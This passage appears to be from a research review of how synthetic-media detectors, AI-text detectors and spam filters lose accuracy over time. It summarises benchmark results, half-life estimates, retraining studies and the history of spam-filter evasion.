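The lowest recent scores come from video. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 genuine clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 matching fakes. The best of nine published detectors had an AUC of 0.697, compared with 0.899 on Celeb-DF++, an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces. Another detector fell from 0.943 to 0.498.

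All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of real videos with manipulated faces. The new generators produce the whole scene, so there may be no boundary between a false face and a real background for a detector to find. The result is strong evidence against relying on a detector trained on face swaps, but much weaker evidence about detectors whose operators keep them up to date.

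People also found these videos difficult, recognizing only 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other recent collections. They accepted 76.0% of the genuine clips, which gives a J of 0.29, somewhat better than guessing.

Video detectors can learn to recognize wholly generated videos. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that, after further training on a large set of these videos, almost all the detectors it tested had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on fakes from the same generators, including those that had been hardest to detect. The detector that scored 0.498 on DF26 reached 0.928 in this test, but only 0.791 and 0.828 when the genuine footage came from other sources. One detector stopped improving at 0.80, probably because its method retrains only a small part of the network.

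### What high benchmark scores measure

High scores on unfamiliar generators may be weaker evidence about specialized detectors than they seem. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, compared these detectors with deliberately simple ones called linear probes. They took large models trained on general video, images or speech, left them unchanged, and used a weighted sum of the numbers the models computed to separate genuine items from fakes. The table compares their best probes with the strongest specialized detector they list for each benchmark. For speech, that detector is the strongest single system they list for a 2019 benchmark, and the measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

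| Material | Measure | Linear probe | Strongest listed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video | AUC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Manipulated faces | AUC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| Synthetic speech | Equal error rate | 4.78% | 4.04% |

Pagon and colleagues argue that high scores on these benchmarks largely reflect a general understanding of video, images or sound, and do not prove that a detector has learned anything specific to forgery. They also found that a generator tended to be easier to detect when its output was closer, in the probe's features, to the fakes in the training data than to genuine material. A generator can thus be new to a detector but similar to one it has already learned. A benchmark with many such generators will make detectors look more durable than they are.

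The comparison favors the probes, partly because it omits stronger detectors. One detector that failed on DF26 had an AUC of 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, the same collection of manipulated faces, although it was trained on different data and scored on whole videos instead of single frames. The table also gives the probes' results for whichever of the large model's successive layers worked best on the test, and someone building a real detector would have to choose a layer without knowing those results. For manipulated faces, layer 6 gave an AUC of 0.797 and layer 11 gave 0.483.

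The results for FOX support the audit's main point. A classifier trained on top of an unchanged DINOv3 had an AUC of 0.988 on five generators from an older benchmark but 0.799 on Chameleon, which is harder. DINOv3's general features may still be a sound basis for a durable detector, since they do not depend on the traces of any one generator. The video probe was trained on fakes from only one generator, and its AUC across all 31 generators in the benchmark ranged from 0.63 to 1.

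### How much retraining recovers

The simulation by Fontana and colleagues best indicates how many new examples a detector needs. The table shows the AUC across all six datasets at the end of the simulation, using the best updating strategy in each case. About half of each monthly sample was fake. The last column shows models trained on about 5.8 million examples from all the datasets together.

| Model | 160 examples a month | 320 a month | 800 a month | All data together |
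|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.704 | 0.839 | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.871 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Atto | 0.719 | 0.753 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| FastViT-T8 | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.705 | 0.726 |

With 800 examples a month, every model came within about 0.035 of its score with all the data, and updating took less than a hundredth of the computing time. With 160 examples a month, three of the four models fell at least 0.1 short of that score. These scores combine results on old and new datasets, so they do not measure recovery on the newest generator alone. The experiments also do not show how much performance a detector could regain with only a few dozen images, which may be all an operator has in the first days after a generator's release.

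Training only on new examples takes even less computation, but the detector gets worse at detecting images from older generators. At 800 examples a month, this reduced ViT-Tiny's score from 0.932 to 0.777. Pellegrini and colleagues tested a compromise in which each update uses all the images from the latest generators, half of those from the previous update, a third of those from the one before, and so on. Its average AUC on the next group of generators was only 0.009 lower than with full retraining, and it used 43% as much computation. The saving grows as old data accumulate, and they project that after 20 years each update would need about 12% as much computation as full retraining.

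DECODE, which refits its final layer after each update, retained old knowledge even better. It averaged 99.36% accuracy on the generators it had learned, with 0.39% forgetting, and 95.36% on 11 others. Cai and colleagues deliberately mixed very different kinds of generator instead of following release dates, so the 95.36% figure does not predict accuracy on future generators.

These results count against the strong form of the prediction. Detectors often lose accuracy when a new generator appears, but they usually remain well above chance if their training data were recent and varied, and further training restores most of the lost accuracy. The operator still has to obtain examples from each important new generator, and the detector will miss more fakes until then.

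### Attackers and material in circulation

In all of these experiments, nobody was trying to beat the detector. Thakur and colleagues explicitly assume that the person producing the fakes simply uses a newer generator and has no access to the detector's scores, parameters or training data. Someone who could submit images and see the results might try several generators and keep whichever one worked. FOX's mean AUC of 0.961 would offer little protection against that person, who could choose the generator on which it scored 0.536.

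The test material is also cleaner than what people post. Shykula and colleagues cut every clip to five seconds and rejected genuine footage with captions or a second visible person. AI-GenBench simulates the compression that images undergo online but leaves out images with only one part altered. Both benchmarks have correct labels and a large share of fakes. Averages across generators usually give an obscure model as much weight as one with millions of users. To measure how much accuracy detectors lose on social media, researchers have to collect fakes that people shared and establish whether each item is genuine.

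## Synthetic-media detectors measured on content in circulation

X (formerly Twitter) publishes Community Notes data that can be used to test detectors on content in circulation. In Community Notes, volunteers attach notes to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used the notes to find 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, it used an equal number of authentic photographs posted with misleading captions, matched by year.

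The researchers ran six systems on these images, about 21,700 in all, without retraining the systems. SPAI, RINE and B-Free are specialized detectors. Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and the researchers asked them whether each image was AI-generated or real. The table gives the combined results for the three years.

| System | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
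|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 0.22 |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 0.40 |

All six systems missed a larger share of fakes over time. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, the true-positive rate fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, from 82.2% to 62.2% for Gemma 3 and from 61.1% to 45.7% for Grok. False-positive rates stayed roughly level, whereas they would have fallen too if the systems had just become less likely to flag anything.

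### A rough half-life

Chrysidis and colleagues also give accuracies for RINE and Gemma 3 in the first and last half-years, so we can estimate how quickly J fell. When a test set has equal numbers of fake and genuine items, J = 2 × accuracy − 1. The false-positive rate is the true-positive rate minus J.

| System | Period | True-positive rate | Accuracy | J | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
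| RINE | First half of 2023 | 74.7% | 74.2% | 0.48 | 26% |
| RINE | Second half of 2025 | 39.3% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 | First half of 2023 | 82.2% | 75.4% | 0.51 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 | Second half of 2025 | 62.2% | 65.4% | 0.31 | 31% |

If J shrinks by the same proportion every year, the time it takes to halve is

*t* × ln 2 / ln(*J*₀/*J*₁),

where *J*₀ and *J*₁ are the first and last values and *t* is the time between them, here about 2.5 years. The half-life comes out at about one year for RINE and three and a half years for Gemma 3. Chrysidis and colleagues don't give half-yearly accuracies for the other systems, but if B-Free's and Grok's false-positive rates stayed at their three-year averages, their half-lives were about one and a half and three and a half years.

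Changing the threshold would not have restored RINE's performance. If the scores of fake and genuine images follow bell curves of equal width, its two error rates imply that its AUC fell from about 0.82 to 0.56. By late 2025, even the best threshold would have raised J by less than 0.01.

These half-lives are rough because each comes from two points, which fit a straight line as well as an exponential curve. On a straight line, RINE would have reached chance around April 2026, whereas on the curve it would still have had a J of about 0.04 that autumn. The researchers also balanced the two kinds of image by year rather than by half-year, so the formula for J is only approximate.

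The labels are a bigger worry. The researchers assigned them by a vote between keywords in the notes and two classifications by Gemma 3, which was given the note as well as the image. When they checked 100 images of each kind by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the miscaptioned ones. Random errors at those rates would reduce the measured J by up to 17%, but by the same proportion in every period, so the half-life would not change. The measured half-life would be too short if labelling got worse as the fakes got better. Gemma 3 also had an advantage in the test because it had helped to assign the labels, although Grok had not, and its performance declined at about the same rate.

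Two other problems could bias the measured decline in opposite directions. The vision-language models learned from web data that may have included some of the older test images, which would inflate their 2023 scores and exaggerate the decline. But the test includes only fakes that somebody noticed, and if the most convincing fakes of 2025 escaped notice more often than those of 2023, the true decline was steeper than measured.

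The vision-language models may have remained effective for longer because they rely partly on what an image shows, which can still be implausible after a better generator removes the traces that specialized detectors look for. All three recognized a fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, probably because the scene was implausible, while all three specialized detectors missed it. The vision-language models accepted a fake picture of Joe Biden in a believable scene, but the specialized detectors caught it.

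### Why B-Free did better in the laboratory

B-Free did poorly on X, yet when Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained it, its AUC was 0.888 on the newest generators in their test. Part of the difference comes from the training data. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) had Stable Diffusion reconstruct real photographs, so that each fake would differ from its original only in the traces the generator left. They also used copies in which the generator had repainted part of the picture. The released version of B-Free was trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022, according to *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), and the retrained version on much more recent ones.

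Old training data can't be the whole explanation, because Guillaro and colleagues reported good results for their own version of B-Free on 27 generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both released in 2024. The images from X were harder in other ways. Social networks compress what people upload, and users crop pictures and share screenshots. B-Free also wrongly flagged 28% of the authentic photographs from X, and newer generators cannot have caused those errors.

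The two results also use different measures. The laboratory result is an AUC, while the result on X is given as error rates at B-Free's default threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, those error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.68, so the threshold explains only part of the gap. Most likely, the condition of images on X lowered B-Free's accuracy throughout, and newer generators caused most of the decline between 2023 and 2025. Running the original and retrained versions on the same images from X would show how much each factor matters.

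### Fakes that people sent in for checking

TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service, let journalists and later the general public submit suspicious media for analysis. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. The material came from TrueMedia.org users and from posts that X users had flagged. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, then trained each one further on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The first three columns of figures are mean AUCs for the open-source detectors.

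| Material | Earlier benchmarks | 2024 collection, no retraining | 2024 collection, after further training | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract reports that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, relative to the original AUC. The audio and image figures match the detailed results, but the video figure should be about 41%. Relative falls also understate the damage, because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. The detectors lost 89% of their advantage over chance on video, 97% on audio and 92% on images.

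Further training recovered most of the loss for audio, some of it for video and almost none for images. Chandra and colleagues attribute the image result to the small training set of under 1,200 images. (They give two AUCs for one retrained image detector, 0.73 and 0.55. The table uses the lower one, which fits their reported average gain better.) The training and test items came from the same year and sources, so these results show how well retrained detectors handle current fakes, but not how well they would handle the next year's.

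The error analysis helps show what retraining can fix. Before retraining, two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to be generated by a diffusion model than on other videos, and retraining cut that gap to 5.4%. But for videos with fakery outside the face, such as altered objects or locations, the gap grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most of these detectors analyze faces for signs of forgery, and training them on more examples does not change that.

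The commercial models did much better than the unmodified open-source ones. The image model in the table caught 71% of the fakes, and its precision of 99% implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. The audio result is less impressive than it looks because the labels partly reflect the judgements of commercial detectors, the kind of product being tested. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded suspicious and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. On the other hand, the collection was probably harder to classify than ordinary social media content, because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves.

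### Political deepfakes

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political fakes from social media along with real items that people had called fake. Twelve academic detectors had AUCs of at most 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos, even though they were trained on a dataset published in 2025. Three detectors from a completed programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had AUCs of 0.30 to 0.57 for images. One of them missed 99% of the fake images and every fake video. Lin and colleagues suspect that a lack of maintenance explains these results, but also note that many such detectors were designed for particular kinds of manipulation.

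Some maintained products did better. When the researchers ran nine commercial tools on the images in September 2025, four had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.96, while the other five ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. On video, the best of three tools reached an AUC of 0.78 and missed 66% of the fakes at its default threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest AUCs in the study, 0.97 for images and 0.85 for videos. However, paid vision-language models can search online, so they may sometimes have found an article that identified the fake.

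Accuracy is a misleading measure on this collection, because about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos are fake. A program that labelled everything fake would have been more accurate than all three commercial video tools and five of the nine image tools. Incode, a product for identity checks, was 91% accurate on the images it accepted, but its AUC was 0.53, so its scores barely distinguished fake from real. The collection has only about 32 genuine images. Reality Defender, the most accurate image tool, seems to have flagged four of them as fake, a false-positive rate of 12.5%, but with so few images the true rate could easily be about 4% or 25%.

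### Thresholds chosen in advance

Researchers usually report an audio detector's equal error rate, which they calculate at a threshold chosen using the correct labels for the test recordings. An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing those recordings. To measure how much this matters, *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tested five detectors on recordings from social media. The detectors had been trained on ASVspoof5, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech.

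One of these collections, In-the-Wild, dates from 2022 and contains real and fake recordings of celebrities. The table shows how the best detector performed on it at four thresholds. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

| How the researchers set the threshold | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal error rate on the test recordings themselves | 91.4% |
| Highest F1 score on ASVspoof5 | 88.1% |
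| Equal error rate on ASVspoof5 | 77.6% |
| Default of 50% probability | 64.7% |

Choosing a sensible threshold in advance lost only about three points, but an operator could not have known which of the last three would work best.

The second collection, SocialDF, appeared in 2025 and comes mostly from Instagram. No threshold helped much on its recordings, where the best F1 score was 53.1%, compared with about 49% for tossing a coin for each recording. With the default threshold, the three detectors that the researchers ran on full-length recordings classified every recording as genuine.

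Newer voice generators may explain the difference. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) found that detection became abruptly harder with speech synthesizers released after 2022. *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) found that detectors trained on standard benchmarks did poorly on deepfake audio from real scams, including advertisements. The SocialDF results may also understate the detectors' ability. The dataset labels whole videos, and Schäfer and Steinebach extracted the sound, so a video with a swapped face and genuine speech would count as fake audio.

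### Detectors of AI-written text

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy. OpenAI reported that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, which gives a Youden's J of 0.17. The best commercial detectors are now far more accurate on ordinary AI text.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, reviews and extracts from novels, and on matching passages from four language models. They also tested an older OpenAI detector, based on the RoBERTa model and trained only on GPT-2 output. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5, with the range of miss rates across the four language models.

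| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa flagged nearly everything, which gives it a J of only 0.03 to 0.04.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on text from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and all three detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero in a smaller test. The models improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026, but their ordinary output did not become harder to detect, which is evidence against the idea that better models inevitably write more like people, at least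 when nobody asks them to. When Epoch AI had the models imitate particular authors, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages, and 24% to 29% of scientific ones.

When detectors are used on content in circulation, nobody knows which items are actually AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero disagreed about 118 of them, including 108 that Pangram had flagged and GPTZero classified as human. Two detectors that both do very well on test passages can therefore disagree about more than a fifth of the articles that one of them flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check for false alarms on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but could not estimate how many AI-written essays the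 detectors missed.

Human writing may also be changing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the later researchers probably used AI, and others may have written in a style that now resembles AI text. The detectors' scores can't separate these explanations, or distinguish a paper AI wrote from one it polished. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80% of them.

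Detectors' results vary widely when people try to avoid detection. Companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas applied one to their AI passages, Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer on AI-written and AI-edited abstracts, and both detectors then missed at least 96%. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and abstracts may be unusually easy to disguise. Even so, Pangram's success against one humanizer did not predict its result against another.

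## Email archives: how spam filters aged and what kept them working

Spam filters have a much longer record than detectors of synthetic media. Much of the evidence comes from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has kept since 1998. He collects the messages at trap addresses that nobody uses for ordinary mail, so whatever arrives there is almost certainly spam.

### Six filter releases and twelve years of spam

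SpamAssassin is a free filter whose developers write rules for typical features of spam, such as a scrambled spelling of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and the filter flags a message if the scores of its matching rules add up to more than a threshold, usually 5. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the filter, from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million archived messages sent between 1998 and early 2010. This let them test old filters on later spam and new filters on earlier spam. They switched off blacklists and other outside sources because many past versions of those no longer existed.

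The new rules in each release matched the most spam around the time it came out, and less in later years. The 2009 release was the only exception, probably because it was recent. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers noticed each release and changed their tactics. But developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and spam tactics go out of use anyway, so the rules would probably have matched less spam over time even if spammers had ignored the filter. For example, by the end of 2003 senders were already giving up a trick that hid words among HTML code, months before SpamAssassin had rules against it, though other filters may have caught it earlier.

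The researchers also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. Weighting each group by its size gives a rough true-positive rate for each release across the whole archive.

| Release | Share of archived spam flagged |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | 30% |
| July 2003 | 39% |
| June 2004 | 35% |
| June 2005 | 44% |
| January 2007 | 80% |
| June 2009 | 87% |

The 2009 release had an obvious advantage, because its developers could have seen nearly all of this spam before they wrote the filter. The group of messages that became the most common kind of spam after 2004 is a fairer test. The releases from 2002 to 2004 caught at most 7% of it, the 2005 release caught 22%, and the 2007 and 2009 releases caught essentially all of it. Yet this group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the period, so many senders either found no way around the new rules or didn't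 look for one.

Old rules failed badly on new spam, but an update restored detection for years. This is evidence against the strong form of the pessimistic prediction. However, the archive contains no legitimate mail, so the later releases may have caught more spam partly by flagging more mail of every kind.

Updates could also make the filter worse at catching spam it had once caught. Between the 2007 and 2009 releases, the developers deleted 253 of 636 rules and added 92. By 2010, the kind of spam that the 2007 release handled best was becoming more common again, perhaps because spammers had noticed that the newer rules were worse at catching it. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together, because spam comes from many independent senders, some of whom use techniques that are years out of date.

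### Techniques that died out and techniques that lasted

Most techniques became less common once SpamAssassin had a rule against them, but some became more common. The table gives the share of spam that used each technique before and after the release that introduced the rule.

| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
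| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by a temporary internet address | 1% | 7% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The techniques that died out were mostly careless mistakes or habits that a spammer could fix by changing a line of code. Five of the ten persistent techniques that Guerra and colleagues list involve the name a computer gives when it contacts a mail server to send mail. Spammers increasingly sent their mail through hijacked home computers, whose names look different from those of a company's mail server. These names are harder to change than the wording of a message, which may explain why these signs lasted. The signs may also have become more common because more computers were hijacked, regardless of what the filter did.

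### Training on old mail

Filters that learn from examples can age more slowly than handwritten rules. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested a filter that breaks the first part of each message into four-character sequences and learns which of them suggest spam. They trained it on one month of a person's mail, tested it on that person's most recent month, and repeated this with older and older training months. The first of the two mailboxes had 160,000 messages from about eight months, with legitimate mail mainly in English. The second had about 207,000 from eleven months, with legitimate mail in French and English.

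The AUCs were so close to 1 that the researchers reported 1 − AUC instead. The last two columns of the table convert that figure to the share of spam the filter would catch while flagging 0.1% of legitimate mail, assuming the scores of spam and legitimate mail follow bell curves of equal width.

| Mailbox | Filter reads | 1 − AUC, recent training mail | 1 − AUC, old training mail | Spam caught, recent | Spam caught, old |
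|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Whole message | 0.02% | 0.1–0.2% | 97% | 84–90% |
| English | Body only | 0.6% | 1.7% | 68% | 46% |
| French and English | Whole message | 0.015% | 0.025% | 98% | 97% |
| French and English | Body only | 0.02% | 0.1% | 97% | 90% |

With whole messages, old training mail made little difference in the bilingual mailbox, well within the margin of error. In the English mailbox, it would have raised the share of spam the filter missed from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, which the owner would notice. Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that a filter trained on fairly old mail can sometimes remain acceptable, contrary to the common belief that filters need constant retraining. They tested only two mailboxes and one type of filter, over less than a year.

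The filter was less accurate, and its accuracy fell faster over time, when it could read only the body of each message. In the bilingual mailbox, it did almost as well with headers alone as with whole messages. Headers record how software put a message together and which servers passed it on. The researchers suggest that spammers kept changing their text but still sent it through the same kind of network of hijacked computers.

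Training the filter on new spam and older legitimate mail unexpectedly made it flag a large share of legitimate messages, even when the older mail was only a month or two out of date. The filter had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam, using clues such as server names and software versions. Removing these clues solved most of the problem. Even then, adding only new spam made the filter worse at recognizing legitimate mail in the bilingual mailbox, and adding only new legitimate mail made it worse at catching spam.

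### How live mail differs from a test set

Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that treating spam filtering as ordinary text classification addressed only part of the problem. In a working mailbox, the proportion of spam keeps changing. For one user whose records Fawcett examined, the daily proportion ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Losing a legitimate message is also usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one, and only the user knows how much worse.

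The best filter can depend on how much of the mail is spam. Suppose a cautious filter catches 80% of spam and flags 0.1% of legitimate mail, while an aggressive one catches 95% and flags 1%. Count each miss as one point of harm and each false alarm as ten. When 32% of mail is spam, the cautious filter does about 71 points of harm per 1,000 messages and the aggressive one does 84. When 90% is spam, the cautious filter does 181 points and the aggressive one does 55. A provider that compares them on one fixed test set could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

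The content of spam also changes, often in bursts. In April 2003, spammers sent large numbers of offers for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and within months the words typical of that campaign were little use for detecting spam. Other topics, such as pornography and cheap mortgages, persisted. Fawcett treated deliberate evasion as a separate cause of change, and suggested that defenders might conceal their methods or release updates faster.

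*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) tracked changes in spam across 5.1 million messages from the Spam Archive. Business offers were the most common topic until 2004, after which the leading topic changed often. By 2013 it was account information, including fake notices from social networks. The average message passed through about two computers on its way to the recipient in 1998 and almost eight in 2013, which made senders harder to trace. Spammers also copied long lists of recipients less often, possibly because filters had begun checking for them.

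Wang and colleagues were responding to a claim that the spam business was dying, which was based on spam's share of email falling to a five-year low in 2012. They concluded that spammers were becoming more sophisticated. They tested no filters, so their results show how much spam changed but not how often filters missed it. The trap addresses may also have attracted unusual spam, and senders can forge some of the routing information.

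### Reports, reputation and authentication

Large email providers can adapt much faster than SpamAssassin's developers did, partly because their users tell them about mistakes. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, described user feedback as "key to this filtering process". Google gets a fresh label for a missed message when someone reports it as spam, and an example of legitimate mail when someone signals that they want a sender's mail in their inbox. The experiments on one-sided updating suggest that the examples of legitimate mail are just as necessary. Reports are imperfect labels, because people may report newsletters they signed up for and won't report a scam they believe.

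Operators can automate some retraining. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) built a group of blog spam classifiers that detected when its performance might be declining and retrained itself without new human labels. It stayed accurate with significantly fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule. In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, the filter also had to keep changing, but its performance did not decline in the long run.

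Gmail also considers the IP address and domain that a message comes from. Rewording a message costs a spammer almost nothing, but escaping a bad reputation requires new domains or newly hijacked computers. Reputation is useful only if spammers can't easily borrow someone else's, and three standards help to prevent that:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
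- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that links a message to a domain and reveals whether anyone has altered the signed parts.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets its owner tell receivers how to treat mail that fails.

Passing these checks means that complaints about a message count against the right domain. It doesn't show that the message is honest, because spammers can authenticate domains they own.

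Google announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) that from February 2024 anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail, and keep spam complaints low. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tells these bulk senders to keep the rate of user-reported spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender whose 5,000 messages all count towards the rate, those limits are 5 and 15 complaints. A sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

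Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and may now temporarily or permanently reject mail that breaks the rules. These rules put much of the work on legitimate senders. Kumaran argues that attackers hide among bulk senders who set up their systems badly, so legitimate mail becomes easier to tell from spam when those senders improve.

### What content filtering contributed

It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to classifiers that analyse message content, because no large provider seems to have published a test in which it removed one defence at a time and measured the effect.

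The archive studies suggest that content matters but is not enough. Even with years of hindsight, SpamAssassin's rules caught at most 87% of the archived spam, although a normal installation would also have used blacklists and a classifier that learns from mail. In the English mailbox, filtering on the body alone produced about 30 times as much error (1 − AUC) as filtering on the whole message, including headers. In the bilingual mailbox, the difference was small when the training mail was recent and grew as that mail aged. Headers contain much of the sender information that a provider's reputation system would use, though they are not the same as reputation.

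Some improvements came from outside the classifier. In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm that spammers relied on, and spam reaching the bilingual mailbox dropped abruptly. Email can also become unusable even when a filter works correctly. During the Sobig virus outbreak of 2003, Cormack's filter correctly quarantined the infected messages, but more than 5 gigabytes of them arrived each day, filling the disk and blocking legitimate mail.

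Authentication rules have greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Kumaran reported in 2023 that an earlier, milder requirement had cut the unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures showing that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction, after the bulk-sender rules took effect. Valimail sells authentication services, and the figures don't show how many of these messages were spam. Some surely came from legitimate senders who then set up authentication, and some spammers probably did the same.

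### Gmail's published catch rate

Google said in 2022, 2023 and 2024 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that is right, its defences stayed effective while spam kept changing. But the figure is too coarse to show a trend. The share of spam that Gmail missed could have doubled from 0.04% to 0.08% without making the claim false.

The figure also depends on how Google counts the spam it missed, which its announcements don't explain. A provider knows about the messages it blocked, but it learns about misses mainly from users, who ignore or delete some spam without reporting it and mistake some of the rest for real mail. A catch rate based on reports would therefore be too high. The announcements don't give a false-positive rate either. Cormack warned that filter vendors' commercial interests may conflict with objective evaluation, and the same applies to email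 providers.

Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. That figure must refer to something narrower than Gmail's overall catch rate, such as one part of the system, or to a larger volume of spam, since the overall rate can't have risen by 20% if it was already above 99.9%. The model also reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, which should help Google learn more quickly from the spam it missed. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This is better evidence of improvement because it concerns messages that got through, although the number of reports also depends on how many scams people recognize. Wen expected attackers to adjust and send a second wave later in the season.

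Even a filter that blocks 99.9% of spam misses many messages. Google said in 2023 that it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If those were 99.9% of the total, about 15 million others reached inboxes every day. Gmail had 2.5 billion users in 2024, so that averages roughly one per user every five or six months. Email remains usable at that rate because most missed spam wastes only a few seconds of its recipient's time.

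### Spam written with language models

Language models let spammers produce fluent, varied messages cheaply, which could weaken filters that rely on wording. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how common this is, running detectors of AI-written text on Barracuda's email data. They measured the detectors' false alarms on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, assuming that people had written nearly all of them. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. AI-written text was much less common in other kinds of email attack.

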